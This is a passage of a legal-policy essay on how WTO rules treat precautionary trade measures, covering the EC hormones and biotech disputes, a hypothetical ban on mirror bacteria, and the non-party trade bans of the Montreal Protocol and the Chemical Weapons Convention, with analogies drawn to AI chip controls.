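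## Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

Under the general exceptions, a government has to justify a measure only after a panel has found a breach. By contrast, a measure without a scientific basis is itself a breach of the SPS Agreement on health measures. Two disputes tested how much room this leaves for precaution, and the EU lost both. One concerned its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The other concerned genetically modified (GM) crops. The EU had stopped approving them for about four years, and six member states had banned GM crops that it had already approved.

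### Risk assessments and provisional measures

Article 5.1 requires a government to base its measure on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Under Article 2.2, it may not maintain the measure without sufficient scientific evidence, except as Article 5.7 allows. For toxins or germs in food, the assessment covers the potential for harm to health. For a pest or disease that might enter the country and spread, it has to cover how likely that is and what the biological and economic consequences would be. The Appellate Body held in 1998, in a dispute over Australia's restrictions on salmon, that showing a possibility of entry is not enough.

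Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally before such an assessment is possible. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, an analysis for UNCTAD, set out its four conditions, all of which the government must meet:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available, which can include other countries' measures.
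3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The last two conditions continue to apply after the government adopts the measure, so a ban that was lawful at first can become unlawful if the government does no research.

### Hormone-treated beef

The EU banned meat from cattle given any of six growth hormones because it feared that residues in the meat could cause cancer. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones, complained to the WTO, and in 1998 its Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a risk assessment. The EU's studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert estimated that one in a million women would develop breast cancer from eating such meat, but the Appellate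 Body gave the estimate little weight because it did not come from research on the residues.

The EU also argued that the precautionary principle had become part of general international law, and that applying it required neither agreement among all scientists nor a particular type of assessment. The United States called precaution an "approach" rather than a principle, while Canada thought it might become a principle of law in future. The Appellate Body considered it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to settle the matter. Whatever its status, the principle did not override Article 5.1, because WTO members had not written it into the SPS Agreement as a justification for measures that otherwise breach its rules. The agreement does reflect the principle in Article 5.7, which the EU had chosen not to invoke, and in members' right to aim for more protection than international standards provide.

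The same ruling contains the passage that governments worried about catastrophic risk are most likely to quote. The Appellate Body said that a panel deciding whether evidence is sufficient should bear in mind that responsible governments "commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" where damage to health would be irreversible, for example "life-terminating". This suggests that a panel should accept thinner evidence when the feared harm is worse. But the Appellate Body did not say how much thinner, and it still ruled against the EU's ban, although the feared harm was cancer.

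Other parts of the ruling were more useful to regulators in practice. The panel had made the EU prove that it had a proper risk assessment, partly because its ban went further than international standards. The Appellate Body reversed this and required the complaining states to make their case first. It added that calling a provision an "exception" does not by itself shift the burden of proof or justify a narrow reading. It also held that a risk assessment may consider how people actually misuse a product and need not reach a single conclusion matching mainstream opinion. But a government may not rely on the theoretical uncertainty that remains because science can never prove a product perfectly safe.

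The legal status of the precautionary principle was still unsettled when the WTO panel in the GM crops case returned to it in 2006. The panel noted that many treaties and national laws included the principle, most of them environmental, but that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, and it also declined to decide the question. Druzin and colleagues do regard the principle as general law, but persuading a panel to agree would not by itself change how the panel reads the SPS Agreement. Under the 1998 ruling, that requires "a clear textual directive to that effect". Negotiators who want precaution to count in a dispute therefore have to write it into the operative text.

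### Four years without an approval

EU law required companies to obtain approval before selling a GM crop. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) dates the last approval to October 1998. In June 1999 five member states declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the WTO in May 2003.

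The complainants challenged how the EU had run its approval system, not the approval law itself. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a blog summary of the interim report, points out that the panel said it had not examined whether GM products were safe, whether they were like conventional ones, or whether the EU had a right to require approval before sale.

The EU denied that it had a moratorium, since no law or decision had ordered one. The panel found that one had existed in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, according to a trade press report republished by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network critical of the WTO. But the panel also found that the moratorium was not an SPS measure. According to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, the panel reasoned that the moratorium concerned the timing of approval decisions and that the EU had not applied it to achieve its chosen level of protection.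 The duty to assess risks therefore did not apply to the moratorium, and the complaining states lost all their claims that it lacked a scientific basis.

The complaining states won on a procedural rule in Article 8 and Annex C of the SPS Agreement, which requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel held that the reason for a delay matters more than its length, and that a government may take the time it reasonably needs to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product meets its requirements. It found that the complaining states had not proved undue delay for one GM potato, even though the application had been pending for more than seven years.

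The panel rejected two possible justifications for the general halt. The first was that the existing legislation was inadequate, but the panel said the EU could have approved crops on condition that companies followed the stricter rules it was preparing. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that a government may be cautious, but only within limits, because unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline". A government can still reach a decision when evidence is incomplete, since the SPS Agreement provides for provisional measures in that situation. A government that fears a product is therefore in a stronger legal position if it refuses approval and gives reasons than if it leaves the application undecided.

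| Measures challenged | Number | In breach | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halt in approvals | 1 | 1 | It caused undue delay for at least one product |
| Handling of individual applications | 27 | 24 | The EU did not complete them without undue delay |
| National bans on approved products | 9 | 9 | Governments did not base them on a risk assessment |

The finding on the general halt had little practical effect. The EU had approved a GM product after the case began, so the panel recommended no action. EU officials called the interim report "largely of historical interest", according to Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs*. In an analysis published as the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, the Third World Network concluded from the ruling that a moratorium might still be lawful in some circumstances. That seems right for a short halt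 while regulators investigate a specific danger, but a halt that lasts until legislators agree on a new law is much harder to defend.

### The nine national bans

EU law also contained a safeguard clause that let a member state provisionally restrict a product the EU had already approved. Austria used it three times, France twice, and Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg once each, against varieties of GM maize and oilseed rape. The panel counted nine such measures, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*. Unlike the general halt, these bans were SPS measures, so the governments needed a scientific basis for them.

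All nine bans failed for the same reason. The EU's own scientific assessments were favourable for every one of the products, and the panel found that none of the national governments' studies and documents was a risk assessment. This left only the EU's assessments to support the bans, and a government can hardly base a ban on a favourable assessment.

The EU replied that governments may follow a respected minority of scientists, as the Appellate Body had held in the hormones case. The panel accepted this rule but said the minority view must be part of the risk assessment itself. The EU had not identified any uncertainty or dissent in the assessments, or explained why such uncertainty or dissent would justify a ban.

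The EU's other defence, under Article 5.7, was that whether evidence is sufficient depends on how much protection a government wants. Evidence that satisfied EU regulators might therefore not satisfy a more cautious government, such as Austria's. The panel disagreed, holding that evidence was sufficient if it allowed a proper risk assessment, which the EU's scientists had already carried out. Their work still counted as a risk assessment even if a particular government found it imprecise. The bans therefore failed the first of the four conditions, and the panel concluded that they breached Articles 5.1 and 2.2.

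According to Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses*, the member states could comply by withdrawing their bans or producing a proper risk assessment. The European Commission decided not to appeal, but many member states were less willing to accept the outcome. Oliva and Zarrilli record that when the Commission proposed in December 2006 to make Austria lift its bans on two varieties of maize, only four of the 25 member states voted in favour.

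Mexico more recently lost a similar case under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which has its own chapter on health measures. In 2024 a panel found that Mexico had not carried out a risk assessment before restricting GM corn. Mexico had submitted a database of scientific material but had not analysed it, and a party apparently has to draw a reasoned conclusion from the studies it collects. The panel also rejected Mexico's defences based on public morals and natural resources, as CBAN's *CUSMA USMCA GMO corn panel decision summary* shows.

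### Insufficient evidence and uncertainty

The panel in the GM crops case drew on a 2003 ruling about apples. Japan had restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Decades of research mostly suggested that ripe, healthy apples did not spread the disease, but Japan still had doubts and invoked Article 5.7. The Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, in either quantitative or qualitative terms. Article 5.7 does not cover uncertainty that remains after extensive research.

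The Appellate Body relaxed this approach somewhat in 2008, when the hormones dispute returned. The EU had commissioned new studies and in 2003 replaced its ban with a permanent ban on one hormone, oestradiol, and provisional bans on the other five. International standards, which rested on existing risk assessments, treated four of those five as safe, and there was no standard for the fifth. The panel held that the EU could invoke Article 5.7 only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called into question the fundamentals of earlier knowledge. The Appellate Body found this too strict. New evidence from a qualified and respected source can be enough if it casts doubt on the earlier conclusions, although scientific controversy alone is not. A government that wants more protection than the international standard provides may also need different research, so the evidence behind the standard may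 not be sufficient for that government.

This comes close to the EU's unsuccessful argument in the GM crops case. Howse and Horn (2009) think the 2008 ruling probably reduces the weight of the earlier panel's findings on risk assessment and precaution. But the Appellate Body did not decide whether the five provisional bans met the conditions, so governments still lack an example of new evidence strong enough to meet them.

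The distinction at first favours a government facing a danger with no track record. Without data, nobody can carry out an adequate assessment, so the government easily meets the first condition. Meeting it becomes harder once a few studies exist and some regulator concludes from them that the risk is low. Oliva and Zarrilli warn that, on the panel's reasoning, one WTO member's assessment might prevent all the others from taking provisional measures.

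The distinction is also poorly suited to rare disasters. Ten years of field trials may reliably show how a new crop affects insects and soil but reveal almost nothing about an event that would occur once in a million plantings. A panel could call the resulting assessment adequate because it covers the usual effects, and could then treat the remaining fear as the theoretical uncertainty that the Appellate Body excluded in 1998. A government in this position should identify the specific outcome that the assessment did not address and argue that the evidence on it is insufficient.

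### Whether the rules punish early action

Critics argue that these rules require more from science than it can provide. *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement of the World Trade Organization* (Islam, 2021) states that treating scientific evidence as conclusive ignores the inherent limits of science. *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* (Vecchione, 2012) objects that a government has to prove a gap in knowledge, which makes precaution very hard to defend in a dispute. The rules also raise a practical concern for poorer countries. Several governments in sub-Saharan Africa relied on the international biosafety treaty when they adopted strict rules on GM crops, but the panel declined to apply the treaty because some WTO members had not joined it. Few of these African countries have the laboratories to produce their own assessments.

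Vecchione's objection depends partly on who carries the burden of proof, and the case law on this is inconsistent. In the apples case, the panel required Japan to prove that the evidence was insufficient. The panel in the GM crops case treated Article 5.7 as a right rather than an exception, so the complaining states had to prove that the EU had failed to meet its conditions. Lang (2008) prefers the word "exemption", which the Appellate Body used in another dispute with Japan. The classification matters because a government invoking Article 5.7 has limited evidence by definition and will often lose if it carries the burden.

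Defenders of the rules reply that the rules screen out protectionism and leave each state free to choose its level of protection. Trade lawyer Peter Van den Bossche, in *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech* (2006), described much of the public reaction to the GM ruling as ill-informed and alarmist. In Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU*, he wrote that the conclusions would not change the EU's system for deciding on GM products. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* defends the Appellate Body's overall record on science, but concedes that the Body's test for sufficient evidence may impair a state's right to choose its level of protection.

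The reply is persuasive for the bans that failed. The European governments had years to write an assessment explaining why they disagreed with the EU's scientists, and did not produce one that satisfied the panel. The reply is less persuasive as a general defence, because a right to choose zero risk is of little use if another regulator's favourable assessment removes the only legal basis for exercising it.

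The cases also suggest that a restriction is hardest to defend once an official body has declared the product acceptable, which is when the losing governments acted. A restriction imposed very early, before anyone has assessed the danger, fits Article 5.7 rather well, so the critics have the timing slightly wrong. A government that suspects a catastrophic risk therefore has a legal reason to act before others publish reassuring assessments.

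### An import ban on mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), by the research organisation RAND.

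A group of 38 scientists has warned that mirror organisms could endanger other life, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with its title. Some scientists are campaigning to ban or heavily restrict the research, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). RAND describes the policy discussions as still emerging.

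If a state banned imports of mirror bacteria now, the SPS Agreement should apply to most of the ban, because it covers measures against disease-causing organisms that threaten plants and animals. Its definitions less clearly cover a germ that threatens only people, through laboratory accidents. If the state wants to rely on Article 5.7, it should therefore name protecting crops and livestock as one of the ban's aims.

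The state easily meets the first condition because there is no organism to test, so nobody can estimate how likely it is to become established or how many it would kill. The opponents' best argument is that the fear is purely theoretical, but the state can answer with laboratory findings on mirror molecules, which do exist. Mirror proteins, for example, resist the enzymes that break down ordinary ones and tend to provoke weak immune responses. With these findings and the scientists' warning, the state should also meet the second condition. The findings do not prove that a whole mirror bacterium would thrive, and it might struggle to find food it could digest, but Article 5.7 requires only that the state act on the information available.

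The third condition is more awkward, because the most direct way to learn about mirror bacteria would be to make some, which the state wants to prevent. But Article 5.7 does not prescribe a method, so the state could fund experiments on how immune cells respond to isolated mirror molecules, or computer models of how the bacteria might feed and spread. It could also fund work on detection. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that detection may now be possible. A state that banned the bacteria and stopped all related research at home would probably fail this condition.

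Under the fourth condition, the length of a reasonable period depends on how hard the missing information is to obtain. In a 1999 case about tests on fruit varieties, the Appellate Body found that Japan had waited too long because the information was relatively easy to collect. Information about mirror bacteria is much harder to collect safely, so a provisional ban could last for many years. The state would still need to conduct real reviews, perhaps every three years, and publish its reasons for keeping the ban. A law declaring the ban permanent would fall outside Article 5.7, and the state would need an assessment of likelihood that nobody can yet provide.

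Meeting all four conditions would not excuse discrimination. Article 2.3, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, forbids measures that discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, including between the regulating state and others. A state that banned foreign mirror bacteria while allowing its own universities to create them would have great difficulty justifying the difference in treatment.

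Nobody exports mirror bacteria yet, so nobody has a reason to challenge a ban on them. The first dispute is more likely to concern related products, such as mirror-image molecules, which could help researchers find new medicines and, unlike bacteria, cannot reproduce. If the state banned these molecules too, an exporter could argue that there was enough evidence about a particular molecule for an ordinary risk assessment. The exporter could also propose detection at the border as a less restrictive alternative to excluding whole categories of biological material. The state would do better to limit its ban to organisms that can replicate and to separately regulate the tools for making them.

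The ban would be hardest to defend if a foreign laboratory made a mirror bacterium, kept it in sealed containers for two years and reported that infected mice had survived. The laboratory's government might publish a favourable assessment and demand access for the product. Under the reasoning in the GM crops case, provisional measures might then be unavailable to any state. The state with the ban could answer, using the 2008 reasoning, that results from a few mice do not show what would happen in forests and oceans, and that its level of protection requires evidence on that. The state would be wise to say so in the original law, where it could also list what it would need to know before lifting the ban.

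States could also settle much of this in advance through an international standard. The SPS Agreement recognises standards from three bodies, one each for food safety, animal health and plant health, and Article 3.2 presumes that measures conforming to them are lawful. If the animal and plant health bodies adopted a standard against moving mirror bacteria across borders, any WTO member could enforce it without first proving that the evidence was insufficient. The presumption would apply even in disputes brought by governments that had opposed the standard, so those governments would have good reason to fight its adoption. Adopting the standard is likely to be easier before any company has a mirror bacterium to sell.

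## Trade bans on non-members in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Some treaties forbid their members to trade in a dangerous product with any country that has not joined. Such a rule treats WTO members differently on its face, and Brazil lost the tyres case because a treaty obligation alone did not justify exempting its partners from the import ban. Yet two of the most widely accepted treaties contain such rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and controls trade in their ingredients. No government has challenged either treaty's trade rules at the WTO.

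### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and electronics cleaning, carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. Two chemists warned of this in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

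Governments negotiated the protocol under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) before the science was settled. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), West Germany's delegate conceded that nobody had established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and harm to human health, but argued that proof would in all probability come too late for effective action. The protocol was therefore a precautionary restriction. Its first version required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze both for three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Later amendments turned the cuts into phase-outs and added more chemicals.

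Article 4 governs trade with non-parties. It required parties to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties by January 1990, within a year of the protocol's entry into force. The export rule was weaker at first. In the 1987 text, UNEP's *Article 4*, only developing-country parties had to stop exporting these chemicals to non-parties, starting in 1993. Developed countries could continue, but from 1993 they had to count those exports as part of their own capped consumption. The current text, UNEP's *Article 4*, extends the export ban to every party.

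The parties next listed six categories of products that contain the chemicals, including vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties.

Article 4 also required the parties to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided against it. Their expert panel had found that traces of the chemicals would be very expensive to detect in some goods and undetectable in others, so the cost greatly outweighed any benefit to the ozone layer.

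The rules on technology are softer. Parties must discourage the export to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce them. Equipment for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals is exempt.

A country that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. In 1997, 163 countries belonged to the protocol, but only 72 had ratified its 1992 amendment. Many countries were therefore parties for CFCs but non-parties for chemicals added later.

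Paragraph 8 provides an exemption from all the bans on chemicals and products. It allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that the country fully complies with the phase-out schedules and Article 4, and if the country has submitted data to prove it. A compliant non-party must therefore also refuse to trade with non-parties that do not comply. A draft from April 1987 would have ended this exemption after a fixed number of years, but the final text has no such limit. According to a note from the British government's Global Atmosphere Division, non-parties had until 31 March 1993 to notify the treaty's secretariat that they complied and to send their data.

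### GATT's advice to the negotiators

The negotiators considered trade law before they adopted these rules. In February 1987 their sub-group on trade provisionally concluded that GATT's health exception would permit different treatment of non-parties if it was clearly not arbitrary or unjustifiable. The sub-group thought the exception for exhaustible natural resources might also apply. According to UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues* (1987), several experts thought there would be no discrimination at all if non-parties could escape the restrictions by demonstrating full compliance.

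Two months later, a legal expert from GATT told the negotiators that the health exception would allow the article. He stressed that GATT's member governments would decide the matter, normally when one of them complained about another, so his opinion was not binding. He also said, as a practical rather than a legal point, that a challenge became more likely as the parties restricted more products. The bans have since depended on the absence of a complaint at least as much as on his reading of the law.

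### Whether the bans raised participation

By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people between them, remained outside the Montreal Protocol. The protocol reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

The OECD considers South Korea perhaps the most important country that the trade rules brought into the protocol. South Korea could probably have become self-sufficient in the chemicals, since its production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. But it also exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The threat to electronics came mainly from a possible ban on goods made with CFCs, so South Korea may have joined partly to avoid a restriction that the parties decided a year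 later not to impose.

Money also influenced countries' decisions to join. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until after June 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. India and China had made clear that they would not join without adequate assistance. The fund received $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for those two countries' accession. The OECD argues that the fund brought in India and China, and that the bans then made joining the best choice for almost everyone else, because each new member shrank the market left to outsiders. It also says that nobody can separate the effects of the fund and the bans. The bans had begun only in January 1990, so the small number of developing countries that joined before the fund was agreed does not show that the bans were weak.

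Statistical evidence on the effect of these bans is limited. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* analyses 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015 and finds that those with more trade restrictions later attracted more members and amendments. This association may not be causal, because governments may be more willing to include trade restrictions in treaties they expect to grow. The study provides no new estimate for the Montreal Protocol, and it notes that Beron and colleagues disputed in 2003 that trade rules had made the protocol more attractive to join. The bans probably helped, but the record does not show that they would have worked without the funding.

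### The ozone bans under WTO rules

A party's ban on importing CFCs from a WTO member outside the protocol would have breached MFN treatment, because the same chemical could still enter from other parties. It would also have breached Article XI of GATT, as would a ban on exporting CFCs to that member. If the member had complained, the party would have needed an exception to justify the bans.

The GATT exception for exhaustible natural resources fits the ban well, because it requires a measure to operate together with restrictions on domestic production or consumption, and every developed party was phasing out its own CFCs. The health exception is also available, but the ban's necessity is harder to prove than it looks. The protocol already capped each party's consumption, including imports. A party that bought a tonne of CFCs from a non-party had to buy or make a tonne less elsewhere, so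 the import ban did not reduce domestic use.

The ban contributed to ozone protection by denying factories in non-parties an export market, which gave companies less reason to move production there. The OECD found very few documented cases of relocation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so limiting production abroad also counts as protecting the importing country. The complaining state would reply that the ban's real purpose was to make it join the treaty. The 2001 shrimp ruling would help the party defending the ban, because it upheld an import restriction that was designed to change practices abroad and followed serious negotiations.

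The compliance rule is the best defence of the trade restrictions under the chapeau, as British officials recognised when they considered how to treat Taiwan. Taiwan was negotiating to join GATT as a customs territory, but it could not join the protocol because the parties did not treat it as a state. Ian Fletcher, of the UK trade department, argued that a government's policy on CFCs was one of the "conditions" that the chapeau compares, so parties could restrict trade with Taiwan if its policy fell short. If Taiwan complied, he wrote, a ban would be "gratuitous (and thus probably GATT-illegal)". On this view, the legality of a ban depends on how a government controls the chemicals, whether or not it has signed the treaty.

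A weakness of the compliance rule is that, read literally, it required a poor country outside the protocol to meet the rich countries' deadlines to keep trading. The protocol gave developing-country parties with low consumption ten extra years to make their cuts. China's consumption of CFCs and halons almost doubled between 1986 and 1994 and India's nearly tripled, as the protocol allowed. But paragraph 8 tests a non-party against the main schedules, and the article on the ten-year delay applies only to parties. The parties could answer that the developing-country parties had accepted a final deadline. A new treaty would be safer if it tested each non-party against the schedule that would apply to it as a member.

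No GATT or WTO panel has ruled on the Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with non-parties. While important countries were still outside the protocol, GATT allowed a losing government to block the adoption of a panel report, so a complaint was unlikely to achieve much. By the time the WTO had replaced that system with a stronger one, the remaining non-parties included no significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. The OECD adds that governments were reluctant to question a treaty that so many had signed. The legal case for the bans looks good, mainly because of the compliance rule, but the lack of disputes adds little to it, since countries with nothing to gain do not usually litigate, even over a clear breach.

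The negotiations that WTO members launched at Doha in 2001 did not settle the matter, because the mandate covered only how WTO rules apply among countries that have joined the same environmental treaty. New Zealand's *Negotiations under Paragraph 31(i) of the Doha Ministerial Declaration* (2002) therefore discusses the Montreal Protocol and two other treaties in terms of their parties. The talks left non-parties' rights as they were and ended without an agreement.

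In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment extends Article 4 to HFCs, banning trade in them with non-parties from 2033. Fifty countries had not yet ratified the amendment, according to the WTO's chapter on the protocol, written around 2023. If a WTO member with an HFC industry is still outside the amendment in 2033, it will have something to gain from a WTO complaint against the bans.

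### The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. It sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules by their risk and the extent of their civilian use. Rautenbach and Kumar set out the rules for each schedule in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections.

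| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Little or none | Forbidden |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Forbidden since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | Often in large commercial quantities | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

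Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals is tightly limited even between parties. A party may transfer them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and it may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on.

The ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties covers purchases as well as sales. It took effect three years after the convention did, and until then exporters needed a certificate of the chemical's intended use. The ban does not cover certain products containing only small amounts of the chemicals, or consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

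Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties still require a certificate from the importing government. The certificate must state the types and quantities of the chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. The government must also promise that buyers will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not transfer them again. US export regulations, published in the eCFR, likewise prohibit exports of Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals to non-parties.

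The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's compliance rule. A non-party that proved it had no chemical weapons, and even invited inspectors to check, still could not buy thiodiglycol for its textile industry. This would be a serious weakness under the general exceptions, because the ban depends on membership alone. The parties could reply that the convention's inspections and declarations bind only members, and that inviting inspectors once is a poor substitute for a permanent duty to accept them.

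Egypt and Israel are WTO members but not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The bans on selling them Schedule 2 chemicals breach MFN treatment and Article XI. The certificates required for Schedule 3 chemicals probably breach MFN treatment too, since the MFN rule covers export formalities. The parties' more natural defence is the security exception, which has no chapeau, or the related exception for duties under the UN Charter. The danger of chemical weapons is well proven, but the bans are precautionary because they block sales even without evidence that the particular buyer would misuse the chemical.

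As with the ozone bans, no case has tested these defences, mainly because governments have had little reason to bring one. The banned trade is small by design, and a complaining government would have to explain why it wanted ingredients for chemical weapons while declining to join the treaty against them.

### The quarrel over the Australia Group

The preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention also expresses a desire to "promote free trade in chemicals". Under Article XI, parties may not maintain restrictions on peaceful trade in chemicals with each other that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the convention. They must also review their existing chemical trade regulations to make them consistent with the convention's purpose.

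The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, is older than the convention. Australia convened it in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients from Western companies. About 40 countries and the EU now take part. They agree on a common list of goods that need an export licence, and each government decides for itself whether to grant one.

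The list goes well beyond the convention's schedules. It includes equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors, as well as hydrogen fluoride, an ingredient of some nerve agents. Industry also uses hydrogen fluoride to make refrigerants and etch computer chips. Members apply these controls even to countries that have joined the convention and accepted its inspections.

Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and, for many years, India objected that this broke Article XI. They argued that a country that opens its chemical plants to international inspectors has already given the assurance the convention requires. They also argued that a second check by a group of exporters keeps the division between suppliers and customers that the convention was meant to replace. Iran could add that it had been the victim of the attacks that led to the group's creation.

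The group's members reply that Article XI forbids only restrictions that are incompatible with the convention, and that licensing helps them carry it out. Article I forbids parties to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons, and a government that never examines its exports would struggle to comply. The members also say that they refuse few licences. Joining the convention also doesn't guarantee that a state will comply with it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Syria joined in 2013 but later lost some of its rights under the convention because it had used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections.

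In 1992, to help conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, the Australia Group's members said they would review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties in full compliance with the convention. The group and its critics have disagreed ever since about who decides whether a party complies fully. Under the Montreal Protocol, a meeting of all the parties decides whether a non-party qualifies for trade, whereas each Australia Group government judges compliance for itself. Article XI seems to support the group's position when a government refuses a sale to a suspicious buyer, but it supports the critics' position more when a government requires licences for every country outside the group, whatever its record. India, a prominent critic, joined the group in 2018, but this did not settle the legal question.

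The same controls raise WTO issues. A restrictive export licence can breach Article XI of GATT, and a government that waives licences for fellow members of the group denies MFN treatment to everyone else. Unlike in the ozone case, several aggrieved governments have publicly called the restrictions unlawful, although under the convention rather than under GATT. Pakistan, Cuba and India have been WTO members since 1995, but none has brought a case. Iran, perhaps the most persistent critic, cannot bring one because it is not a member.

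The critics probably had practical reasons for not bringing a complaint, even if their grievance was real. They would have faced the security exception, and a complaint about a refused licence would have drawn attention to the buyer. India and Pakistan also run their own export controls, which a ruling against the group could have put at risk.

### Technologies with greater civilian value

In 1987, goods and services worth $28 billion a year depended on CFCs in the United States alone, and industries there insisted that no economically viable alternatives existed. But DuPont, the largest American producer, had announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Some of them turned out to be cheaper, particularly for cleaning electronics. A country that joined the protocol therefore gave up a group of chemicals but could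 still have refrigerators. A country that joined a treaty limiting a technology without substitutes would give up much more, so an equally severe trade ban would put less pressure on it to join.

The chemical weapons schedules are an even weaker precedent for cutting non-parties off from a valuable technology. The restrictions loosen as civilian use grows, and members can export Schedule 3 chemicals, which are produced in large commercial quantities, to non-parties that provide an end-use certificate. DNA synthesisers have many legitimate users, so they look more like Schedule 3 chemicals than like sarin. A treaty modelled on the convention would probably let members sell synthesisers to non-parties whose governments certified the end user and promised to prevent resale.

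*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares AI's possible risks with those of nuclear and biological weapons, but compares the short-term economic benefits that a limit might forgo with those at stake in environmental regulation. Each treaty is therefore only a partial analogy for AI. The Montreal Protocol's parties were themselves giving up the chemicals they denied to others, which made the bans easier to defend as conservation. Some draft treaties would deny AI chips to non-parties while members went on using them. This resembles the protocol only to the extent that members strictly limit their own use and offer the chips to any non-party that proves it observes the same limits.

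Compliance would also be harder to prove. The protocol's parties could judge a non-party largely from its figures for production, imports and exports. Counting chips or synthesisers shows who owns them but little about how the owners use them, so a compliance rule would need inspections or other monitoring that a non-party might refuse.

Members could make joining more attractive by sharing the technology's benefits, as the ozone fund shared the costs of conversion. Wasil and colleagues point out that the OPCW supports members' peaceful uses of chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications. The sums would have to be far larger than the $240 million the ozone fund received for its first three years. An excluded country with a large industry at stake would have the money and motive to bring a WTO case, and no ruling has found a ban on trade with non-parties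 lawful.

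## Clauses that decide which treaty prevails: biosafety, NAFTA, conflict diamonds and tobacco

The ozone and chemical weapons treaties ban some trade with non-parties, but neither has a clause that establishes whether those bans or GATT prevail. States that restrict a technology together can settle this by adding a savings clause to their treaty, which preserves the parties' rights and duties under other treaties, or a conflict clause, which establishes which treaty prevails when a state cannot obey both. They can also obtain a waiver from WTO members or negotiate a carve-out in a trade agreement.

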